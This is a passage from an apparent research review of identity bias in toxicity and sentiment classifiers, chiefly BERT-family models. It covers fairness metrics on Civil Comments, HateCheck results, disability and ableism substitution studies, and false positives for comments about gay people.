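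The negative exponent gives extra weight to the groups with the lowest values. If eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.75, the ordinary average is 0.928 and the power mean is 0.908. Kumar and Kumar (2021), in *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection*, print the exponent as 5. That would give 0.935 and favour the groups the model already serves best. The final score gave a quarter of the weight to each part:

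score = 0.25 · (overall AUC + M_subgroup + M_BPSN + M_BNSP)

Even with the negative exponent, failing one group lowers the final score only modestly. In the example, the ninth group's drop from 0.95 to 0.75 reduces the final score by about 0.01.

The three bias terms leave out groups with few comments. The contest's data page, reproduced in *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, lists 24 identity labels but limits the evaluation to those with more than 500 examples in the test set. Kumar and Kumar name the nine that qualified: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. Transgender, other gender, bisexual, other sexual orientation, physical disability, intellectual or learning disability, and other disability all had too few examples. A model could therefore have flagged every harmless comment about wheelchair users with almost no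 effect on its score.

Published counts show how far short the transgender label fell. *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, on the dataset-sharing platform Hugging Face, lists 1,804,874 training comments and two test sets of 97,320 comments each. Borkan and colleagues' group counts match the size of the training set. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) reports 2,759 comments that mention transgender people across all three sets, compared with 2,499 in the training set. The difference implies about 260 such comments in the two test sets combined, and the same subtraction gives about 1,065 for gay and lesbian people.

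The other widely used list of groups comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models on data unlike their training data. Its CivilComments-WILDS benchmark uses the comments with identity labels and keeps eight groups: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white.

| Label in Civil Comments | 2019 Kaggle contest | CivilComments-WILDS |
|---|---|---|
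| Gay or lesbian | Counted separately | Part of LGBTQ |
| Bisexual | Not counted | Part of LGBTQ |
| Transgender | Not counted | Part of LGBTQ |
| Psychiatric or mental illness | Counted separately | No group |
| Physical, intellectual or other disability | Not counted | No group |

Merging the labels brings bisexual and transgender people into the evaluation, but Borkan and colleagues counted more than four comments about gay people for every one about transgender people, so the LGBTQ result mostly describes comments about gay people. None of the eight groups covers disability, and later work still uses them. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), for example, evaluates a DistilBERT classifier on the same eight.

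### BERT-family results on Civil Comments

Duchêne and colleagues trained several BERT relatives and some older networks on the same 310,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. They combined the bias measures across groups with a power mean, as the contest did.

| Model | Overall AUC | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.980 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.964 |
| HateBERT | 0.979 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.959 |
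| XLM-R | 0.979 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 0.958 |
| RoBERTa, standard loss | 0.981 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.962 |
| RoBERTa, focal loss | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.960 |
| BiLSTM (older, reads word by word) | 0.975 | 0.864 | 0.876 | 0.957 |
| ResNet44 (convolutional, fixed word vectors) | 0.953 | 0.822 | 0.788 | 0.950 |

Every model ranks comments well overall, but noticeably worse when harmless comments mention a group. DistilBERT has nearly the same overall AUC as RoBERTa trained with focal loss, a method that gives more weight to comments the model has trouble classifying, but their BPSN values differ by 0.027. BNSP is high for every model, so these models are more prone to wrongly flag harmless comments that mention a group than to miss abuse that mentions one.

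The models had the lowest subgroup and BPSN AUC values for comments about gay, Black, Muslim and white people. Duchêne and colleagues show the results for individual groups in a chart and give few numbers, but they report that RoBERTa with focal loss had a BPSN AUC up to 0.1 higher than a convolutional network for comments about gay, Black and Muslim people.

Kumar and Kumar give exact subgroup AUCs, but for four older LSTM and convolutional models. The average was lowest for comments about Black people (0.858), followed by gay people (0.862), white people (0.885), Muslims (0.904), mental illness (0.920), Jewish people (0.932), men (0.941), women (0.946) and Christians (0.961). Duchêne and colleagues found the same four groups at the bottom, so the order probably holds roughly for BERT-family models too. White people are among those four, which suggests that a low value partly reflects how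 heated the discussion of a subject is. The large language models tested in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) were also clearly less accurate on the LGBTQ subset of Civil Comments than on the male and female subsets.

CivilComments-WILDS splits each of its eight groups into toxic and non-toxic comments and reports the lowest accuracy among the resulting 16 sets. A DistilBERT classifier labelled 92.2 per cent of all comments correctly, but only 56.0 per cent of those in its worst set. Training with group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, raised the lowest accuracy to 70.0 per cent.

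The 36-point difference does not measure identity bias alone. Worst-group accuracy can be low because a program wrongly flags harmless comments about a group or because it often misses toxic comments in general. For example, only 8 per cent of Civil Comments are toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would be right 92 per cent of the time on the full collection. Its worst-group accuracy would be zero, although it ignored identity completely.

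A high AUC does not guarantee that a model is accurate at a particular cut-off. The DistilBERT model of Duchêne and colleagues had an AUC of 0.98. At a cut-off of 0.5, it found 90 per cent of the labels that raters had assigned across six kinds of toxicity, but only 36 per cent of the labels it assigned were correct. The researchers had discarded nine tenths of the harmless training comments to balance the data, which probably made the model more likely to label comments as toxic. A site using the model would still have to find a better cut-off.

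### HateCheck

Some important kinds of harmless sentence are rare in collections of real comments. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the test sentences in *HateCheck* to fill this gap for hate speech, which they define as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to it. They drew up 59 candidate tests from earlier research and from interviews with 21 staff at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and kept 29. Eighteen cover types of hate, such as threats, dehumanising descriptions, hate phrased as a question and hate with altered spelling. The other 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants".

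Most of the sentences come from templates, which Röttger and colleagues filled with terms for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each sentence and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement). The researchers removed unclear sentences and others made from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless.

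The study tested two BERT-base classifiers, one trained on 24,783 tweets from the Davidson dataset and the other on 99,996 tweets from the Founta dataset. It also tested Perspective's "identity attack" score and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. The Davidson model labelled 75.5 per cent of the hateful sentences correctly but only 36.0 per cent of the harmless ones. For the Founta model, the figures were 65.5 and 48.5 per cent. SiftNinja labelled nearly all sentences harmless, so it was correct on only 9.0 per cent of the hateful ones but 86.6 per cent of the harmless ones.

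| Harmless sentences | Cases | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group ("I live with two …") | 126 | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% |
| Praise of a group | 189 | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | 133 | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 173 | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| Condemning hate without quoting it | 141 | 29.1% | 29.8% | 18.4% |
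| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% |

The percentages show how much of the text each system labelled correctly, so the Davidson model labelled about four in five neutral mentions of a group as hateful. Both BERT models have the same design, so the training tweets probably explain the large difference between them on neutral mentions. All three systems did badly on text that argued against hate, a failure that several interviewees had described.

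For the comparison between groups, each group had the same 421 template sentences, with only the identity phrase changed.

| Group | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% |
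| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% |

These accuracies mostly measure how well a model detects hate. The harmless tests that name a group have 762 cases in total, or at most about 109 per group, so roughly three quarters or more of each group's 421 sentences are hateful. A program that labelled every sentence hateful would be at least 74 per cent accurate, about the same as either BERT model for gay people. A model can therefore have high accuracy for gay or trans people in this table and still produce many false positives.

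Similarly, the 37.1 per cent for disabled people amounts to 265 errors, of which at most about 109 can be false positives, so the Founta model must have missed well over a hundred hateful sentences about disabled people. Perhaps its training tweets contained little abuse of disabled people, and it never learned to connect the phrase "disabled people" with hate. That would make false positives about disabled people less likely but leave them less protected from abuse. The Davidson model got 71.0 per cent on the same sentences, so neither figure describes BERT in general.

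Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a HateCheck test shows little more than the absence of a particular weakness. The test sentences are in English, average about nine words and have no surrounding conversation. The seven groups they cover don't include bisexual or non-binary people, and disability is a single category. Hate speech is also narrower than toxicity. HateCheck labels "You make me sick" as non-hateful when it is said to an individual, but a toxicity classifier would be right to give it a high score. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

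### Wrong labels and small groups

Error rates can mislead when the labels are wrong. Suppose raters mark 20 of 100 harmless comments about gay people as toxic, and a classifier trained on similar ratings flags only those 20. Its measured false positive rate is zero, because the test counts the 20 as correct detections. A better classifier that flagged none of the 100 would be counted as missing 20 toxic comments. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures assume reliable labels and that this assumption does not always hold. A substitution test avoids this problem.

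The labels depend on who gives them. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three pools of American raters judge the same set of Civil Comments: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and raters who were neither. A rater's pool made a statistically significant difference to how they rated comments about identity. How researchers process the labels also matters. Borkan and colleagues report that 28 per cent of comments about gay people are toxic, while Kumar and Kumar report 19 per cent, although both use Jigsaw's labels.

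Group labels introduce errors too. The contest's data page gives the example of a friendly comment that begins "Continue to stand strong LGBT community". Of its raters, 80 per cent said it mentioned gay or lesbian people, 60 per cent bisexual people and 30 per cent transgender people. With the usual cut-off of half the raters, it does not count as mentioning transgender people. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) also points out that a toxic comment with an identity label may not be aimed at that group. For example, an insult to a politician in a thread about same-sex marriage can be counted among the toxic comments about gay people.

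Real comments about two groups also differ in subject, length and tone. A gap in false positive rates may therefore arise partly because news readers discuss one group in angrier threads, where harmless comments contain more harsh words. Users whose comments are wrongly removed are affected either way, but the gap alone cannot show how much of it the identity phrase causes.

Every measure is less certain for small groups. Going by the published percentages, about 51 of the roughly 260 test comments that mention transgender people are toxic. By a standard approximation, a subgroup AUC of 0.87 from a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.065. In Kumar and Kumar's results, the subgroup AUCs for gay people and mental illness differ by 0.058, and a difference that large could easily be chance in a group as small as the transgender one. For physical disability, Hutchinson and colleagues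 found fewer than 100 labelled comments. If 50 of them were harmless and a classifier flagged 10 of those, the measured false positive rate would be 20 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 31 per cent.

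## Disability

Mental illness is the only type of disability that Civil Comments has enough comments about for researchers to calculate error rates. Most of the evidence on disability therefore comes from substitution tests. Hutchinson and colleagues ran the most detailed one, on 1,000 Reddit sentences. They used 56 phrases about disability, 22 recommended and 34 non-recommended, in twelve categories, and added "a person without a disability" and "a normal person" for comparison. They collected toxicity scores from Perspective and sentiment scores from Google's Cloud Natural Language API. They do not describe either service as a BERT model, and they used BERT only in their third test, in which a model filled in missing words.

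### Which disabilities move the scores

The first four columns of numbers show the average score shift when a phrase replaces "he" or "she". The last column shows the share of BERT's suggested words that were negative, for recommended phrases only.

| Category | Toxicity, recommended | Toxicity, non-recommended | Sentiment, recommended | Sentiment, non-recommended | Negative words from BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
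| Sight | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 29% |
| Hearing | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.09 | 28% |
| Chronic illness | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.27 | 19% |
| Mental health | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.15 | 19% |
| Down's syndrome | 0.02 | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.01 | 9% |
| Short stature | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 34% |
| Cognitive (dyslexia, ADHD) | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 14% |
| Physical (such as paraplegia) | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 23% |
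| Unspecified | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 20% |
| Mobility (such as wheelchair use) | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.11 | −0.03 | 35% |
| Epilepsy | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 16% |
| Cerebral palsy | −0.02 | 0.08 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 34% |
| No disability | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 18% |

Perspective's score shifts, 0.007 and 0.057 overall, differed between disabilities. With recommended phrases, the score rose by 0.02 to 0.04 in six categories and stayed level or fell slightly in the other six. Mentioning mental illness shifted the score most in the one-line Perspective examples, but raised it by only 0.02 in these longer sentences. Hutchinson and colleagues write that all categories of disability are associated with some toxicity, but their figures support this only for the non-recommended phrases.

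Six categories, including sight and Down's syndrome, have just one recommended phrase. A difference in scores between two of these categories may therefore come from the wording rather than the disability.

Non-recommended phrases raised toxicity scores most in the categories for Down's syndrome, cognitive disability and hearing. Those lists contain slurs and, for hearing, "a deaf and dumb person", so a toxicity classifier should produce much of this rise. But for sight and chronic illness, the recommended phrase raised the score slightly more than the non-recommended ones did.

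The two lists are also open to dispute. The guidelines behind them favour person-first wording, such as "a person with a disability", and the non-recommended list includes "a disabled person", which many people prefer. *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024), a study of hostile language about autism, cites research in which 87 per cent of autistic American adults preferred identity-first wording such as "autistic person". A higher toxicity score for "a disabled person" may therefore be unintended bias, even though the guidelines advise against the phrase.

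The sentiment scores fell by an average of 0.04 for recommended phrases and 0.06 for non-recommended ones. These averages are weak evidence of bias against disabled people, because "a person without a disability" lowered the score by 0.05, as much as "a person with a disability" did. The word "disability" probably causes most of that drop.

Some individual categories show a clearer effect. The phrase that guidelines recommend for people with Down's syndrome lowered the sentiment score by 0.14, while an old slur for them lowered it by only 0.01. "An invalid" caused the largest drop, 0.27, perhaps because "invalid" can also mean "not valid".

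### What BERT predicts about disabled people

For the third test, Hutchinson and colleagues gave BERT unfinished sentences such as "A deaf person is …" and took the ten words it rated most probable. They also replaced "a person" with relatives and friends, such as "my sibling" or "my friend". They then put each word into "A person is …" and scored the sentence with Google's sentiment service. This sentence left out the disability, so the scores didn't include any effect that mentioning disability has on the sentiment service itself. An earlier version of the study, *Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, identifies the model as BERT-large, which is bigger than the BERT-base model that many classifiers use.

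When the phrase was "without a disability", 18 per cent of the suggested words were negative. The share was nearly twice as high for phrases about mobility, cerebral palsy and short stature, and clearly higher for sight and hearing. It was about the same for mental health and chronic illness, and lower for epilepsy, cognitive disability and Down's syndrome. Each phrase produced only about 70 words, so a difference of one or two percentage points is a single word. The baseline is not very stable either, since it was about 15 per cent in the earlier version, which used a slightly different set of relatives.

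"Punished" made up 29 per cent of the negative words suggested for disabled people, more than any other word. The next most common were "forbidden", "cursed" and "banned". "Punished" and "banned" describe how others treat a person rather than a fault in the person, so a high share of negative words does not necessarily indicate contempt.

Across the twelve disability categories, the share of negative words in BERT's fill-in predictions has almost no correlation (about −0.1) with the shift in Perspective's toxicity score for recommended phrases. Mobility, for example, has the highest share of negative words but a toxicity shift of −0.01. Perspective is a different model from BERT, so BERT's associations may still affect a classifier built on BERT, but the fill-in test cannot show whether they do.

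Hassan, Huenerfauth and Alm (2021), in *Unpacking the Interdependent Systems of Discrimination*, extended the test to disabled people who also belong to other groups. They asked BERT-large to complete sentences that used 14 verbs and named up to three identities, such as "The Black transgender deaf person leads …". Their list of gender identities also includes sexual orientations such as gay and bisexual. As in the earlier test, Google's service scored the suggested words without the identity phrases.

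| Identities in the sentence | Sentences | Average sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | −0.013 |
| Disability | 168 | −0.088 |
| Disability and race | 1,008 | −0.080 |
| Disability and gender or sexuality | 2,856 | −0.088 |
| All three | 17,136 | −0.030 |

Mentioning a disability lowered the average score by 0.075 on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding race or gender made no significant difference. When sentences mentioned all three, their average score did not differ significantly from that of sentences that mentioned none.

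Hassan and colleagues suggest that the much larger number of sentences may explain the last result. But a larger sample makes an average more precise without moving it towards zero. A more likely reason is that phrases with three identities are so rare in ordinary text that BERT has little basis for a prediction. One of its suggestions produced "The Hispanic intersex person in a wheelchair perceives perceives". The researchers discarded 61 per cent of all suggested words, mostly because they were ungrammatical or made no sense.

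The study also has no sentences that mention race or gender but not disability, so it cannot show whether a combination is worse than each identity alone. Its list of disability phrases includes "without a disability". The study does support the earlier finding that BERT predicts somewhat more negative words after a mention of disability.

Other pretrained models have similar associations. For *A Study of Implicit Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2022) ran substitution tests on older word-vector models and on transformers, BERT's type of network. They found significant bias against disabled people in every model they tested, 13 in all according to Penn State, their university. In an example from The Statesman's *AI language models show bias against people with disabilities*, a model completed "A deafblind man has …" with "died". Like the other fill-in tests,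 this shows an association learned in pretraining, but not how a finished classifier would score a comment.

### Toxic-BERT and DistilBERT

In 2023, Venkit and colleagues tested three classifiers that were already trained, a DistilBERT sentiment model and two versions of Toxic-BERT. They collected posts from Reddit's disability forum and tweets containing "disability" or "disabled", and replaced those two words with terms from four lists. They also wrote ten templates, five neutral and five with an emotional word such as "heartbreaking". The resulting collection, BITS, has 1,920 sentences.

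In the table below, the figures for posts are average scores, and the figures for templates are average shifts from the control sentences, which mention no group.

| Model and test | Clinical disability terms | Everyday disability terms | Terms for people without disabilities | Common adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-BERT "original", posts | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Toxic-BERT "unbiased", posts | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
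| DistilBERT sentiment, posts | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Toxic-BERT "original", templates | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Toxic-BERT "unbiased", templates | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| DistilBERT sentiment, templates | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

On posts, the "original" version of Toxic-BERT gave everyday disability terms much higher toxicity scores than the "unbiased" version did. On templates, the "unbiased" version had the larger shift. Subtracting the scores for people without disabilities still leaves a larger gap on posts for the "original" version (0.40) than for the "unbiased" one (0.19), so comparing scores on posts with shifts on templates does not explain the reversal.

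This is partly due to one phrase, "mentally handicapped", which raised the "unbiased" version's score by 0.253 on the templates and accounts for half of its average shift. The other four everyday terms raised the score by an average of only 0.06.

The starting scores probably matter too, because the same change in a classifier's output z moves a very low score much less than one closer to 0.5. If a phrase adds 3 to z, the score of a harmless template with z = −6 rises by only 0.045, but that of an angrier post with z = −3 rises by 0.45. The two versions of Toxic-BERT have different networks and training data, so they may give the same text different starting values of z. One version can therefore show the larger shift on templates and the other on posts.

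The reversal may also be an error in the published figures. An earlier paper by Venkit and Wilson used the same everyday terms and reports the same number of altered sentences, but its average for the "original" version is 0.30 on tweets and 0.22 on Reddit posts, or about 0.27 combined, rather than 0.48. The "unbiased" version averages 0.25 in both papers. If the earlier figures are right, the two versions hardly differ on posts.

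The text of the 2023 paper describes sentences about disabled people as 20 per cent more toxic. The same wording appears in the earlier paper, where the gap was roughly 0.2, but it does not fit a score of 0.48 against 0.08. The earlier paper also contains mistakes, such as DistilBERT scores for Reddit that are identical to those for VADER, the word-list tool. In each paper, both versions of Toxic-BERT scored everyday disability terms at least 0.15 higher than terms for people without disabilities. It is much less certain that the "original" version is worse.

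The shifts for single terms on the templates show which words are responsible.

| Term | Toxicity shift, Toxic-BERT "unbiased" | Sentiment shift, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Mentally handicapped | 0.253 | −0.154 |
| Autistic | 0.115 | −0.336 |
| Deaf | 0.067 | −0.305 |
| Physically handicapped | 0.067 | −0.188 |
| Blind | −0.001 | −0.264 |
| Attention deficit disorder | 0.046 | −0.382 |
| Visual impairment | 0.011 | −0.358 |
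| Autism | 0.000 | −0.248 |
| Hearing loss | −0.002 | −0.341 |
| Depression | −0.003 | −0.309 |

The toxicity score depends more on the choice of word than on the disability. "Autistic" raised the score by 0.115, but "autism" did not raise it. "Deaf" raised it by 0.067, while "hearing loss" made almost no difference. The clinical terms probably had little effect because people seldom use them as insults. Internet users do mock each other as "autistic" or "deaf", and raters would rightly mark many of those comments as toxic. A classifier trained on these ratings can learn to link the word itself with toxicity. This puts many autistic people at a disadvantage, because they prefer to be called "autistic".

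Both kinds of term changed the sentiment score, perhaps because clinical words such as "disorder" and "loss" are negative without being rude. "Blind" lowered the sentiment score by 0.264 but left the toxicity score unchanged.

All of DistilBERT's figures show a negative shift, but its size is uncertain. The single-term figures average −0.33 for clinical terms and −0.25 for everyday ones, while the same paper gives group averages of −0.13 and −0.15. For the other sentiment tools, the two sets of figures agree closely.

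The effect of disability terms on DistilBERT's scores varied widely between templates. "I am a … student" averaged 0.61 with common adjectives and −1.00 with everyday disability terms, and "They are parents of a … child" averaged 0.98 and −0.94. But with "My … neighbour has a butterfly garden", everyday disability terms averaged 0.87, only slightly below the adjectives. DistilBERT seldom gives scores near zero, so changing one word can move a neutral sentence from one end of the scale to the other.

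Venkit and colleagues conclude that all the tools they tested are significantly biased against disabled people. Toxic-BERT showed this bias with everyday terms for disability, but clinical terms had no significant effect on its scores for posts or templates.

### Ableist remarks that score too low

Classifiers also make the opposite error of giving low toxicity scores to ableist remarks, which demean or patronise disabled people. Many of these remarks contain no slur or swear word. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 175 ableist comments, mostly from posts in which disabled people had objected to them, and 25 non-ableist ones. They judged 113 of the ableist comments to be implicit, such as patronising praise or intrusive questions, and the other 62 to be openly hateful.

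The researchers had 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans rate comments from 1 to 10. They compared the ratings with scores from three commercial toxicity classifiers and four large language models. They do not describe any of these seven systems as a BERT-family model.

| Rater | Toxicity, ableist comments | Toxicity, other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 |
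| Perspective | 3.34 | 1.90 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 3.39 | 1.34 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.03 | 2.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 2.97 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 1.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 2.53 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 3.06 |

The paper's text gives the three classifiers an average of 2.46 for ableist comments, which can't be the average of these figures because the lowest is 3.34. Either way, the classifiers gave far lower scores than the disabled raters did. The language models came closer, and Llama's ratings did not differ significantly from the disabled raters'.

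The size of the gap is hard to interpret, however, because people rated how harmful a comment was, while a Perspective score is meant to estimate the likelihood that a reader would find it toxic. A classifier could therefore rank the comments correctly and still score them all lower than people did.

A rank correlation avoids this problem because it compares only the order in which comments are ranked, with 1 meaning the same order. The correlation with the disabled raters was 0.36 for Perspective, 0.56 for Azure and 0.57 for OpenAI's classifier. For the language models, it ranged from 0.36 for GPT-4 to 0.51 for Gemini. Azure and OpenAI's classifier therefore did at least as well as the language models, although the language models' correlations cover only the ableist comments. If the classifiers' correlations cover all 200 comments, the comparison favours the classifiers, because a mix of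 ableist and harmless comments is easier to rank than ableist comments alone.

The classifiers' scores fell furthest below those of disabled raters on implicit remarks. The language models also scored these remarks lower than disabled raters did, but their scores for openly hateful remarks did not differ significantly from the raters'. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" a toxicity score of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. They gave 8.40 to a remark praising a blind person's fashion sense "even though you can't see", and Gemini gave it 2.60. Both remarks sound positive, so a classifier that relies on negative words is likely to miss them.

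The language models also sometimes overrated ableism. One comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still hurts them. Claude rated the comment's ableism at 6.6 and Llama at 6.0, while disabled raters gave it 1.33.

There is less evidence about BERT-family models. The two BERT classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested with HateCheck differed widely on sentences about disabled people. *Multilingual HateCheck* tested a classifier built on a version of XLM-R. On sentences about disabled people, the classifier scored 61.2 out of 100 in French, 64.4 in Italian and 72.6 in Chinese. This score was lower than its scores for trans, gay and Black people in Italian, but higher than all three in Chinese. These models do not seem to share a general weakness on sentences about disability. HateCheck's sentences are mostly openly hateful, so they provide little evidence about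 how the models score patronising remarks.

Rizvi and colleagues trained BERT on subtler material. They collected 2,400 Reddit sentences about autism, and three trained annotators read each one in context and judged whether it was ableist. A majority labelled about 10 per cent of the sentences ableist. The annotators often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

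The researchers measured the models with F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are ableist with the share of ableist sentences that the model flags. BERT scored 0.43 before training on these sentences and 0.90 afterwards. The first score means little because BERT had not yet been trained to recognise ableism.

The 0.90 may also be less impressive than it looks. If it is an average over both classes weighted by their size, a program that never flagged anything would score about 0.85. If it applies to the ableist class alone, BERT wrongly flagged at most about 2 or 3 per cent of the harmless sentences. But the researchers describe its false positive rate after training as high, so the weighted average is more likely. The result suggests that BERT can learn something about ableism from suitable examples, but it does not show that BERT detects most ableism.

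Training a model to find more ableism can also increase false positives for disabled people. The same study tested Llama 3 without further training. In a sample of sentences where the annotators all agreed and the language models did not, Llama 3 labelled as ableist 42 sentences that every annotator had judged harmless. Of these, 29 came from discussions within the autistic community. One sentence that the models got wrong criticised an organisation for portraying autistic people as broken.

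### Disagreement between countries

Judgments of ableism also depend on who makes them. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) translated 100 of the earlier comments, 85 of them ableist, into formal and casual Hindi. They collected ratings from 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India, this time on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight language models, four from American companies and four developed for Indian languages, rated the same comments.

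Raters in India and the United States gave the ableist comments similar ableism ratings on average, 6.97 and 6.47 respectively, but they disagreed strongly about some of them. American raters gave "It's amazing how positive you are!" 5.28, and several found such remarks patronising. Indian raters, who tended to see them as encouragement, gave it only 1.63. American raters gave "Are you sure your partner loves you?" 0.67, finding it rude but not specific to disability, while Indian raters connected it with the fear of being a burden and gave it 8.13. A classifier trained on one group's ratings would be wrong about both remarks by the other group's standards.

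The American models gave the ableist comments an average ableism score of 8.56, higher than either group of people did, and the Indian models averaged 6.10. Gemini's toxicity scores were well below the disabled raters' in the first study but well above them in the second, at 8.34 compared with 6.55 for the Americans and 7.13 for the Indians. Phutane and Vashistha used a newer version of Gemini, half the comments and a slightly different scale, so the two results are not directly comparable. But they show that a finding about one version of a model may not apply to the next.

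According to the abstract, all eight models were more tolerant of ableism in Hindi than in English. In the detailed results, seven of them gave significantly lower scores in Hindi on at least one measure, but Nanda, an Indian model built on Llama, did not. The drop was largest for some of the American models, which gave "What is wrong with you?" an average toxicity of 8.32 in English and 3.17 in Hindi. The Indian raters' scores for the comments as a whole did not differ significantly between the two languages.

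## Sexual orientation

Duchêne and colleagues found that the BERT-family classifiers they trained had some of their worst results on comments about gay people. The study has no result for bisexual or heterosexual people, because Civil Comments has too few test comments about them.

The training labels suggest that texts mentioning heterosexual people might get toxicity scores almost as high as texts mentioning gay people. Raters marked 28.3 per cent of comments about gay people as toxic, 22.6 per cent of comments about heterosexual people and 8.0 per cent of all comments. A classifier trained on these labels could learn to give higher scores to any discussion of sexual orientation. The first version of Perspective, which was not a BERT model, fits this pattern. Borkan and colleagues found that its BPSN AUC was low for "heterosexual", though not as low as for "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian".

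### Harmless comments that classifiers flagged

Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, trained BERT separately on four collections of comments: posts from a white supremacist forum, two sets of tweets and Jigsaw's Wikipedia data. BERT marked some harmless comments as toxic, including "i am a gay man, if anyone wants to chat just comment". It also flagged a comment arguing that an actor must be gay because he plays a feminine character so well. This counted as correct because the dataset labelled the comment toxic, but other raters might well have judged it acceptable.

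The researchers also used a program that rates text from 0 (factual) to 1 (personal opinion). In all four collections, the harmless comments with identity terms that BERT wrongly flagged had a lower median score than the toxic ones it correctly flagged, meaning they were more factual. Statements such as "I am a gay man" are at the factual end. The 25 identity terms in the study also covered race, religion and gender, so this result is not specific to sexual orientation.

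In *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals*, Dacon, Shomer and colleagues (2022) ran the "original" version of Toxic-BERT on 9,930 Reddit comments about queer people, and it marked 7,529 of them (76 per cent) as toxic. This is the best-known figure for how Toxic-BERT classifies such comments, but it is not a false positive rate, because the comments came from a collection built to study prejudice and many are plainly hostile. For example, the classifier gave "bisexuals are confused" a toxicity score of 0.977, which is defensible for an insulting generalisation.

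Dacon and colleagues then used Toxic-BERT's labels to train BERT, RoBERTa and HateBERT. BERT reproduced the labels well, with an F1 of 0.95 for toxic comments, but this score only measures agreement with Toxic-BERT. If Toxic-BERT wrongly flags friendly comments about gay people, a model trained on its labels will learn to do the same and score well for it. The new models also added false flags of their own. BERT flagged 17 per cent of the comments that Toxic-BERT had labelled harmless, HateBERT 23 per cent and RoBERTa 24 per cent.

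HateCheck's accuracy figures for gay people combine false positives with missed hate, so they don't give a false positive rate. The published evidence shows that BERT-family models have more trouble with harmless comments about gay people than with most others, but it doesn't include separate false positive rates for "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "straight".

Older results from Perspective give a rough idea of how often the word "gay" goes with a high score. The researchers behind *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) had a language model write continuations of short texts, and scored them with Perspective. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7 per cent of all the texts but in 4.1 per cent of those that scored above 0.5. By Bayes' rule, a text containing "gay" was about six times as likely to score above 0.5 as the average text:

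P(flagged | "gay") / P(flagged) = P("gay" | flagged) / P("gay") = 4.1 / 0.7 ≈ 5.9

One of the researchers read 50 of those texts and judged 16 to be harmless, 17 toxic and 17 unclear. When the team trained the language model only on text with very low toxicity scores, the model produced far less openly abusive writing. As a result, the share of texts containing "gay" among those Perspective still flagged rose to 30.2 per cent.

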